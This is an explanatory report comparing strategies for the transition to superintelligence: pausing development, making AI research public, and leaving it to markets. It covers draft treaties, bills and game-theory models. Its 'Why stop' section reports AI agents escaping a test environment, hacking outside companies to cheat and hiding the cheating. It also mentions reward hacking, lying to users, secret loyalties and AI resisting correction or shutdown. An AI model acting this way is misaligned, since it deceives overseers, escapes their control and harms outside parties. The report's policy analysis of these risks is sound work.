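# Strategies for the transition to superintelligence: pause, strict openness and laissez-faire compared

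## What has to be decided, and why developers race

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and people inside and outside them disagree about how dangerous the attempt is. During the transition, the years between today's systems and the first superintelligent ones, governments and companies have to settle how fast development goes, who gets to see the work, and whether the developers or some public authority makes those choices. Leaving these questions alone is also a decision, because competition then determines how fast development goes.

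Definitions of superintelligence vary. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a nonprofit research group, sets a slightly higher bar, requiring the AI to be much better than the best humans, not just better. The US government uses the term far more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under that order an ordinary chatbot counts as super intelligence, so the official label doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

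### How superintelligence might arrive

Developers make AI models more capable in two main ways. They can use more compute, meaning both the specialised chips in a data centre and the calculations those chips perform to train or run a model. They can also find methods that get more capability out of the same compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Each can partly substitute for the other. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's scenarios, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a system which needs a city-sized data centre to train today may later need only a university's hardware. A rule that limits only chips therefore becomes less effective as methods improve.

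AI systems already produce some of this progress themselves. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the May 2025 model averaged roughly a threefold speedup and the April 2026 model about a 52-fold speedup. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

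Suppose that AI systems do nearly all of the research. They find better methods and use them to build a more capable system, which does the next round of research faster. If each round keeps shortening the next, progress that used to take years could take months or weeks, which is called an intelligence explosion. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic uses to mean an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help. The loop can also stall if chips or electricity run short, if human reviewers can't keep up with what the AI produces, or if more training doesn't give the AI the judgement needed to pick the right research problems.

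Several developers think the loop has started to close. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task a model can finish alone, based on how long the task would take a person. Anthropic reports that for Claude models this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's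 chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and concedes that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. But the expectation extends beyond Anthropic. In July 2026 employees of competing AI companies, eventually 1,386 of them, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose reaction appears in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is among those who accept that AI will keep improving but doubt that superintelligence would bring anything like near-omnipotence. He sees little common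 ground with people who assume that it would.

### Three strategies and five plans

A pause is an enforced halt to the development of more capable general AI, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Strict openness requires companies to develop frontier AI, the most capable of its day, in public view. Laissez-faire leaves the pace and methods of development to companies and markets, and applies only ordinary law afterwards.

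Strict openness comes in two forms. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. With open weights, the developer releases them so that anyone can download, use and modify the model. With total research transparency, the developer keeps the weights secure but publishes almost everything else, including code, experiments and training methods. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for securing the weights because leaked weights would speed up hidden AI projects and make misuse easier. Research transparency helps people who suspect a company of training hidden loyalties into its model, because they can see how the model was trained, which the finished weights don't reveal. People who fear that a few companies will control everyone's access to AI would want open weights instead, since published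 research doesn't give them a copy that no company can switch off.

Pacing, the option between stopping frontier development and leaving it alone, means deliberately slowing it. Amodei, who favours pacing, takes it to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. Much of this safety work is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or society intend.

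The AI Futures Project sorts the choices a US president might face around 2029 into five lettered plans, which its researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Plan D, for "do nothing" or "default", is the race, in which companies automate their own research as fast as they can, with the government as a partner, to beat China. In Plan C, the United States still races but uses its lead for safety work, which gains a few months at most. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to Plan C to make the lead last longer. Plan S is to shut it all down. Plan A is a coordinated slowdown under a deal with China. The project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict it. The recommendation is tentative, as an author from the project wrote in an online discussion of the scenario that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even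 be better than Plan A".

These plans correspond only roughly to the three strategies. Plan S is a pause, and Plan D is close to laissez-faire, though with more partnership with government than free-market advocates would want. Plan A includes total research transparency as one of its rules, but none of the plans corresponds to open weights. The list is also written from the US government's point of view, so the sabotage in it starts on the American side.

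### The race as a two-player game

Many of the people in the race say they would like it to go slower. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* write that companies and countries each face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives a small example. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people monitor it, and many researchers agree that losing this would be a shame. But each company has an incentive to investigate designs that would eliminate this written reasoning, because a competitor will if it doesn't.

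In a simple model, two developers, which could be companies or countries, each choose to hold or to race. The payoffs are illustrative numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. If both hold, each gets 40. A race ends either with a winner, who gets 100 while the loser gets nothing, or with a catastrophe, in which everyone loses 100. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

Suppose first that the danger is fairly low, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if both developers race and 5% if only one does. If both race, each expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. If only one races, it expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. The developer that holds wins nothing and still bears the risk, so it expects −5. Each cell lists developer 1's payoff first.

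| Low danger (10% and 5%) | Developer 2 holds | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds** | 40, 40 | −5, 90 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 90, −5 | 35, 35 |

Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds (90 rather than 40) or races (35 rather than −5). So both race and get 35, although each would get 40 if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold does not help, because each side gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

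If the danger rises to 60% when both race and 50% when only one does, two racers expect 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40 each. A lone racer expects 0, and the developer who holds expects −50.

| High danger (60% and 50%) | Developer 2 holds | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds** | 40, 40 | −50, 0 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 0, −50 | −40, −40 |

Holding is now the best reply to holding. Racing is still the best reply to racing, since −40 beats −50, so the players can end up either both holding or both racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player lacks assurance that the other will hold. Little assurance is needed with these numbers, since a developer does better by holding if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to hold too.

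The two tables differ in how dangerous racing is. Nobody knows the true risk, so developers act on what they believe it to be. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a lone racer's risk of catastrophe passes 30%, but that threshold depends on the prize. If winning is worth 300 instead of 100, the risk has to pass 65% before a developer would rather hold when its rival holds. Both developers also have to believe the risk is high enough. If one believes the first table and the other believes the second, the optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist knows this and races too, expecting a payoff of −40.

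Real participants hold beliefs from both tables. Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" when he signed an accord with technology companies in September 2026, and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. He described a very large prize and did not mention a disaster that the winner would share. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on their owners under current conditions, and he considers this the great difference from nuclear weapons, which seldom threaten the country that holds them. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that careful developers can make the risks very small, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a halt is therefore undesirable as well as infeasible. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if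 it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so its decision to continue depends on its belief about the risk.

The beliefs can change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, afterwards said the industry might have to pace development. Specialists' estimates of the danger also vary widely, partly because they depend on how people are expected to respond to it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if governments cooperate and secure ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort.

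The model leaves out that there are more than two developers, that they choose among many speeds, and that they can watch each other and respond over time, which sometimes makes cooperation easier. It also treats each company or country as a single decision-maker.

### When a plan is naive

People on every side of this debate call each other's plans naive. Kyle Corbitt, in a comment quoted by thezvi, found the politics of Plan A naive because he could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. The charge is useful only if it is defined. In this report, a plan is naive where it requires its participants to do things they have no reason to do. The reason need not be selfish. Fear, law, professional pride and moral conviction all count if they actually influence the people who have to act.

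A plan that is unlikely to be adopted soon isn't necessarily naive, since its proponents may know this and still have good grounds to think that the participants would keep to it once they had adopted it. A plan can also fail because it is wrong about the world. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists the conditions under which different plans could work. Many of these concern facts, such as how quickly AI improves or how hard it is to stop theft, while others concern conduct. For instance, a plan in which one country gets far ahead and keeps the peace goes well only if that country later shares the benefits, so one has to ask why it would.

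The test has three parts. The first is coordination, meaning whether rivals would agree to the plan, given what each believes about the danger and about the other. In the assurance game, they mainly need evidence that the other side is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, they need something that changes the payoffs, so the second part is enforcement. A lone racer in the first table gains 50 by cheating, so a penalty that is certain to be imposed has to exceed 50 to deter it. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 100, which is more than the whole prize.

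The third part is the behaviour of people and institutions. The model treats each actor as a single mind, but this part has to consider executives, officials, auditors, employees and voters separately, each with their own reasons for acting. Plan A passes only half of this test. According to Alexander, its scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart America when it benefits from doing so. Plan A therefore examines the incentives in Beijing much more closely than those in Washington. Laissez-faire faces the same test as any treaty, because it needs companies to spend time and money on safety while their competitors may not.

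## The case for a pause

The leading advocates of a pause think the danger of racing is at least as high as in the second game above. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in AI safety, expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which followed soon afterwards, drafts a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

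Support for a halt extends well beyond MIRI. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The signers include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Plan S in the AI Futures Project's list is a pause of this kind.

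### Why stop

An automated training process adjusts up to trillions of weights in a modern AI model until the model performs well. Nobody can tell from the resulting weights why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. Developers therefore can't set the model's goals directly. They can only reward good behaviour and hope that it has learned the aim they had in mind. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or from reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the developer did not intend.

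The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits this description. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that they tried to hide the cheating and told one another that it broke their instructions. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, but those cases are weaker evidence because the models didn't have to escape first. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left them with internet access.

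OpenAI could learn from its mistake, which is how engineers make most technology safe. MIRI's second premise is that learning from mistakes fails with superintelligence. A system more capable than its developers could stop them from correcting it or switching it off. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Soares has compared the problem to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. The hardest alignment problems may also appear only in systems that capable, so success with weaker ones offers limited reassurance.

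Someone can support a pause without sharing MIRI's confidence in disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is too high, because regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Estimates of that size are common. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. But a 10% risk justifies a pause only if the pause would reduce that risk by more than it adds in new risks.

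Instead of a pause, AI companies propose having AI systems do the alignment research. MIRI's researchers reply that the first systems able to do such research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to get honest work out of systems they don't yet know how to align. The experiment in which Claude agents far outdid two human researchers on a supervision problem is some evidence against the first objection. But humans had written the scoring rules for that problem, and nobody has such rules for judging whether a superintelligence is safe.

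### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft puts the United States and China in charge. If only the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, by its authors' estimate. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, another developer would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. The two therefore form an Executive Council, where each has a veto and which can admit other countries later. A technical body under the Council runs the inspections. Other countries join as ordinary members. Members may buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while countries outside the agreement may not, which gives them a reason to join. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

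Within 120 days, each member must find and declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Large data centres stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into a monitored facility and use them remotely. Members update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch it off. The technical body also tracks new chips from the factory onwards, and the Council may cap yearly production so that no country can stockpile enough to leave the agreement and quickly build a superintelligence.

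The limits on training count the total number of calculations, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

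These numbers fit the limit on clusters, because sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore do small experiments but would find a prohibited run impractical. The top limit is below the amount of compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴, though people could keep using these existing models. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do than how much compute their training takes, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

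The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea but defend it as unavoidable, because algorithmic progress has been cutting the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute. The prohibition covers work towards more capable general AI and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, but it allows applications such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited work. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary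 intelligence gathering.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In its staged version, they start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement. Governments could also declare their chips in stages, for example those in data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those in data centres above 10,000 in the next thirty. But this would give a government more time to hide the smaller data centres.

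The agreement has no end date and could last decades. The suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions are that alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years, that experts agree their methods would work on a superintelligence, and that strong controls on misuse are in place. Even then, development might resume inside a single project under global monitoring. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

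The draft is a year old, and part of it may already be out of date. It aims to stop AI development before systems can do much of the research that produces better AI. Once such systems exist, according to the draft, limiting training is not enough and governments must also control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive inspection. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period ending in October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research (Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). A pause that began now would probably need at least some of those stricter controls.

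### Other ways to pause

Governments could prepare for a pause now and start it only when they see signs of danger. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on strategy recommends building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments halt AI development. People who disagree about whether to halt might still agree on having the option. A serious accident could then prompt a short pause, during which governments negotiated a longer one. Some politicians are working on the monitoring this would need. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a proposal to track how well the most advanced AI systems can do AI research by themselves, including systems that companies use only internally.

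MIRI's researchers don't want a pause to depend on a trigger, because the first unmistakable sign of danger might be the catastrophe itself, and waiting lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Some companies have made promises that depend on triggers. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar commitments. In each case, the company that would lose money by stopping also judges whether the trigger has been reached.

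In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The bill has not become law. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

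The bill would prohibit some systems well short of superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first, according to Reason, is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

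Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors say today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research, so the bill would outlaw systems that people already use. This seems right on a literal reading. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but it bans possession, which goes further than MIRI's draft, which lets people keep running old models. A ban based on a list of traits is also harder to obey than a limit on compute. A developer knows how many calculations a training run will take, but may not find out that a model can deceive people until after training it. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In November Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement alone.

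The definition of superintelligence also changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By the time they unveiled the bill, a system had to exceed human abilities across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A British bill, which the nonprofit ControlAI drafted and the MP Alex Sobel introduced that same month, defines superintelligence by its ability to displace or subvert the human authorities responsible for national security, rather than by comparison with human abilities. The bill defines "precursors" as resources and inputs that could be used to build such a system, which brings it closer to MIRI's approach.

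Another option is to dismantle the industry that makes advanced chips. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that equip them. This is conceivable because the industry is so concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They nevertheless chose to keep the chips, because people benefit from running existing AI on them. In an online discussion, one *AI 2040* author thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A, but worried that it would make cheating more rewarding. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage while the world still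 had many monitored data centres, but a large one if they had been destroyed.

### Whether a pause could end

A pause that lasts until alignment is solved depends on alignment research going well during the pause, and opponents doubt that it would. They argue that researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems, and that a halt would leave them with old ones. One critic points to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and relied mostly on theory and small demonstrations. The critic thinks little of that work, including MIRI's, helped with the systems that followed.

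Researchers in a pause today would start from a better position. They could study dozens of large models that nobody yet understands, and MIRI's draft allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations. This work would probably occupy them for years. But MIRI holds that the hardest problems appear only in more capable systems. If so, success with today's models cannot fully establish that a method would work on a superintelligence. The single monitored project that MIRI proposes for the end of the pause would have to accept some risk that its methods would fail.

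It is also hard to permit alignment research while prohibiting research that makes AI more capable. Training chatbots to follow instructions using human ratings began as alignment work, but it also made them far more useful. Under the draft, the technical body would have to decide which methods to allow in monitored training, and either country on the Council could overrule it. Either country could therefore also block the end of the pause. If American scientists became convinced that alignment was solved while the Chinese government feared that the United States would benefit more from restarting, the United States could only wait or withdraw. Requiring scientific consensus doesn't settle this, because someone still has to choose the scientists.

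Some supporters of a long pause hope that more intelligent people could solve alignment. In the same online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant who had promoted genetic enhancement of adults said that proposal had been far too optimistic and would need major breakthroughs. Several others had more hope for selecting or editing the genes of embryos, which one of them thought could raise intelligence by at least 30 IQ points (two standard deviations). If this worked within twenty years, the children would need another twenty or twenty-five to become researchers, so a pause would have to last about forty years before they could contribute much. Enhancement may be worth pursuing for someone who expects a halt that long, but it would not solve alignment in time to end a pause of five or ten years.

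### The danger of a permanent tyranny

Some opponents would reject a global pause even if it worked. They argue that a body strong enough to stop AI development in every country could become a permanent world tyranny, which might be as bad for humanity's future as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Enforcement would also tend to become more intrusive, because as AI methods improve, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring people's home computers would be wrong. Their research restrictions are meant to prevent the need for it, but they would require monitoring researchers instead.

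MIRI replies that the world is already heading towards a worse concentration of power. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A pause would prevent this and give societies time to decide who should have such power. MIRI adds that the danger of tyranny is lower if countries build the controls together than if one country wins the race and then imposes them. The draft also has precedents in nuclear inspections, export controls and secrecy rules for nuclear research, none of which has produced a world government.

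The reply is persuasive for anyone who expects a few people to control superintelligence soon, but much less so for someone who expects many companies to build AI of similar strength, because then the pause itself would be the main cause of concentrated power. The draft's safeguards also protect the US and Chinese governments better than anyone else. Each can veto the other, so neither could easily use the inspectors against the other, but every other country would live under rules it can't change. Both governments could also keep using existing AI for surveillance of their own citizens, since the draft restricts training more than use.

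A national regulator raises the same worry on a smaller scale. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative column, accepts that the dangers are serious but argues that the Sanders-Casar department would become political because it would decide which advanced systems may exist. Courts and elections could restrain such a department, whereas the Council in MIRI's draft faces no comparable restraint beyond disagreement between its members and countries' ability to leave.

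### What a pause has to assume

The case for a coordinated pause assumes that American and Chinese leaders both come to believe something like the second table, and that each knows the other does. Self-interest would then be enough to make both keep to the pause. Some of the people building AI already talk this way. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. MIRI's researchers admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

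MIRI may be too hopeful in expecting leaders who understood the danger to act on it. The July 2026 escape gave Washington a fairly clear warning, but two months later President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He was using the word for AI in general, which suggests that he was not deliberately rejecting MIRI's argument. Either way, the incident did not produce the shared belief needed for a pause.

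Enforcement has to meet an unusually high standard. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty counts as a success although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. If MIRI is right about the danger, one such failure would defeat a pause. Its researchers think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Small hidden clusters stay harmless only while methods don't improve much, so the limits on chips depend on the limits on research, which are harder to check. Members would also have to be willing to punish each other, including the two that run the agreement.

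Of the three strategies, a pause requires the most sustained effort from people and institutions. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs in each other's countries without using their position to obstruct a rival or steal its secrets. Researchers would have to give up work that many of them consider the most important of their lives, and patients would wait longer for any treatments that better AI might have found. Fear of extinction is a good enough reason for all this if people keep feeling it, but a pause that works prevents the disasters that would remind them of the danger. Supporters of nuclear arms control could point to Hiroshima, whereas officials in the second decade of an AI pause would have to defend it with old forecasts and a few hacking incidents.

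## The case for making all AI research public

MIRI's researchers want governments to slow AI research by limiting who may do it. The AI Futures Project would let companies continue their research under total research transparency, publishing nearly everything except the model weights. It proposed this rule on 9 July 2026 as part of Plan A. The plan also aims to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo named transparency as the plan's second principle, after buying time. The project's researchers worry less about hidden AI projects than about governments and companies making bad decisions during the slowdown, and they think publication would improve those decisions.

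### How it would work

The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres serve customers with finished, approved models, including chatbots, AI agents and the models that control robots. Anyone can send a request, but only the model's verified answers come out, so the weights stay inside. Research data centres, which train new models and run experiments, are more dangerous because an intelligence explosion would happen there. Several companies would each own and run their data centres on a shared campus, where American and Chinese auditors would check that every company logs what it does.

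The logs go into two databases. One is sealed and holds the weights, some of the training data, some settings and the numbers a model produces internally while it runs. Nobody can look at it directly, including the company's own researchers. The other, an open internal database, holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out. People on the campus can read it. A third database, on the public internet, records everything that enters or leaves the campus. Members of the public can request an item from the open internal database, or have an AI search it and write a report, and the item or report is then added to the public database.

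Only about one megabyte per second may leave the campus this way. People bid for the capacity at auction, but everyone gets a free copy of whatever the winner takes out. A megabyte holds roughly two novels' worth of plain text, so the cap hardly delays code or written results, but it greatly delays model weights. Ten terabytes, enough for ten trillion weights at one byte each, would take about 116 days to leave, and a petabyte about 32 years. The cap protects smaller models less well, since one terabyte would take under 12 days. However, a thief would also have to keep winning the auction and disguise the weights in files that anyone could inspect. New models reach the inference data centres through a separate, much faster channel, which needs its own protection.

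Anyone could also buy compute in the research data centres and work there on the same terms as a company's researchers. An academic could experiment on a half-trained model, watch a training run or pay an AI to analyse it.

The publication rule covers research, not customers' conversations, but not all of those conversations would be private. The blogger 1a3orn, a critic of the plan, points out that the AI Futures Project would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their data, while up to 100 billion would run without that guarantee. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

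### Four degrees of secrecy

The project compared total research transparency with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site and can go home, while the public gets reports that American and Chinese auditors have approved and perhaps redacted. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay on the site and may not send any information out. A shutdown, similar to MIRI's proposal, bans research that needs large amounts of compute.

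| Option | What the public learns | Can outsiders check safety claims? | Share of new methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all methods, code and results | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports | Partly, depending on redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing beyond the finished models | No | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research to learn about | No new claims to check | No new methods to leak |

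The percentages are the project's estimates of how much algorithmic progress would escape, and its researchers call them very rough. Full publication would leak only two-thirds, because some progress consists of huge datasets or software fitted to particular chips, which outsiders can't easily copy. Filtered transparency would leak nearly half, because researchers can remember ideas and pass them on. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project's work on the first atomic bombs, even though the project kept that work secret from Congress.

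On these figures, a hidden project would gain about 40% more under total transparency than under filtered transparency, but almost five times as much as under algorithmic security. The researchers still reject algorithmic security because they think that it would be extremely hard to keep methods from a determined government, and that the rest of the world would have to trust the few auditors inside.

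### What outsiders could do with the research

Under Plan A, regulators would judge safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use. Today, the experts who best understand the newest systems work for the companies that want approval. Officials could ask rival companies to review the evidence, and rivals would readily point out a competitor's recklessness, but they also share an interest in opposing rules for the whole industry, and officials would still choose whom to ask. If the evidence is public, an academic or a judge can examine it without being asked.

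Total transparency would also let more people work on alignment. In 2026 most people with the right skills are outside the leading companies and can't study the newest models or see the unpublished experiments.

Making all research public would make cheating in a declared data centre riskier. A company planning a forbidden training run might hope to fool a small team of overworked auditors, but it couldn't prepare for every analysis that thousands of strangers, many of them working for competitors, might run on its logs. Public research could also allow less exact rules. For example, many AI companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because that might teach the models to hide what they are doing. Nobody has a good definition of "too much", but experts who could see the training might recognise it.

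In the discussion under *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the project's reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, one of the project's researchers concedes that most training data would stay hidden in the sealed database, where only AI systems could check it fully. A company could therefore try to use the data to give its model a secret loyalty. Publicity might also discourage honest tests, because a company that has to publish every embarrassing result may prefer tests it expects its models to pass. The project's researchers list this "safety theater" among the drawbacks of their proposal.

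Regulators might also get more information than they could use. One participant in an online discussion of the scenario imagined academics emailing the American regulator to say they suspect an Indian model has quietly become smarter. Other imagined emails complain about bias in a European model, a Brazilian model's persuasiveness and an ocean data centre that harms fish.

Even when everyone can see a practice, governments may disagree about whether to ban it. In the project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban, because pre-release safety tests would reveal little about a system that changes afterwards. Chinese regulators think it's fine. The US president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other until both agree to a ban. 1a3orn objected that this isn't a procedure, and that governments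 would hesitate to sign a deal that leaves such disputes to bargaining power. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that well-informed bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

### How much auditors can learn without publication

METR, which measures how long a task AI models can finish alone, has tried something closer to filtered transparency. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report and answered questions about unpublished matters, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes.

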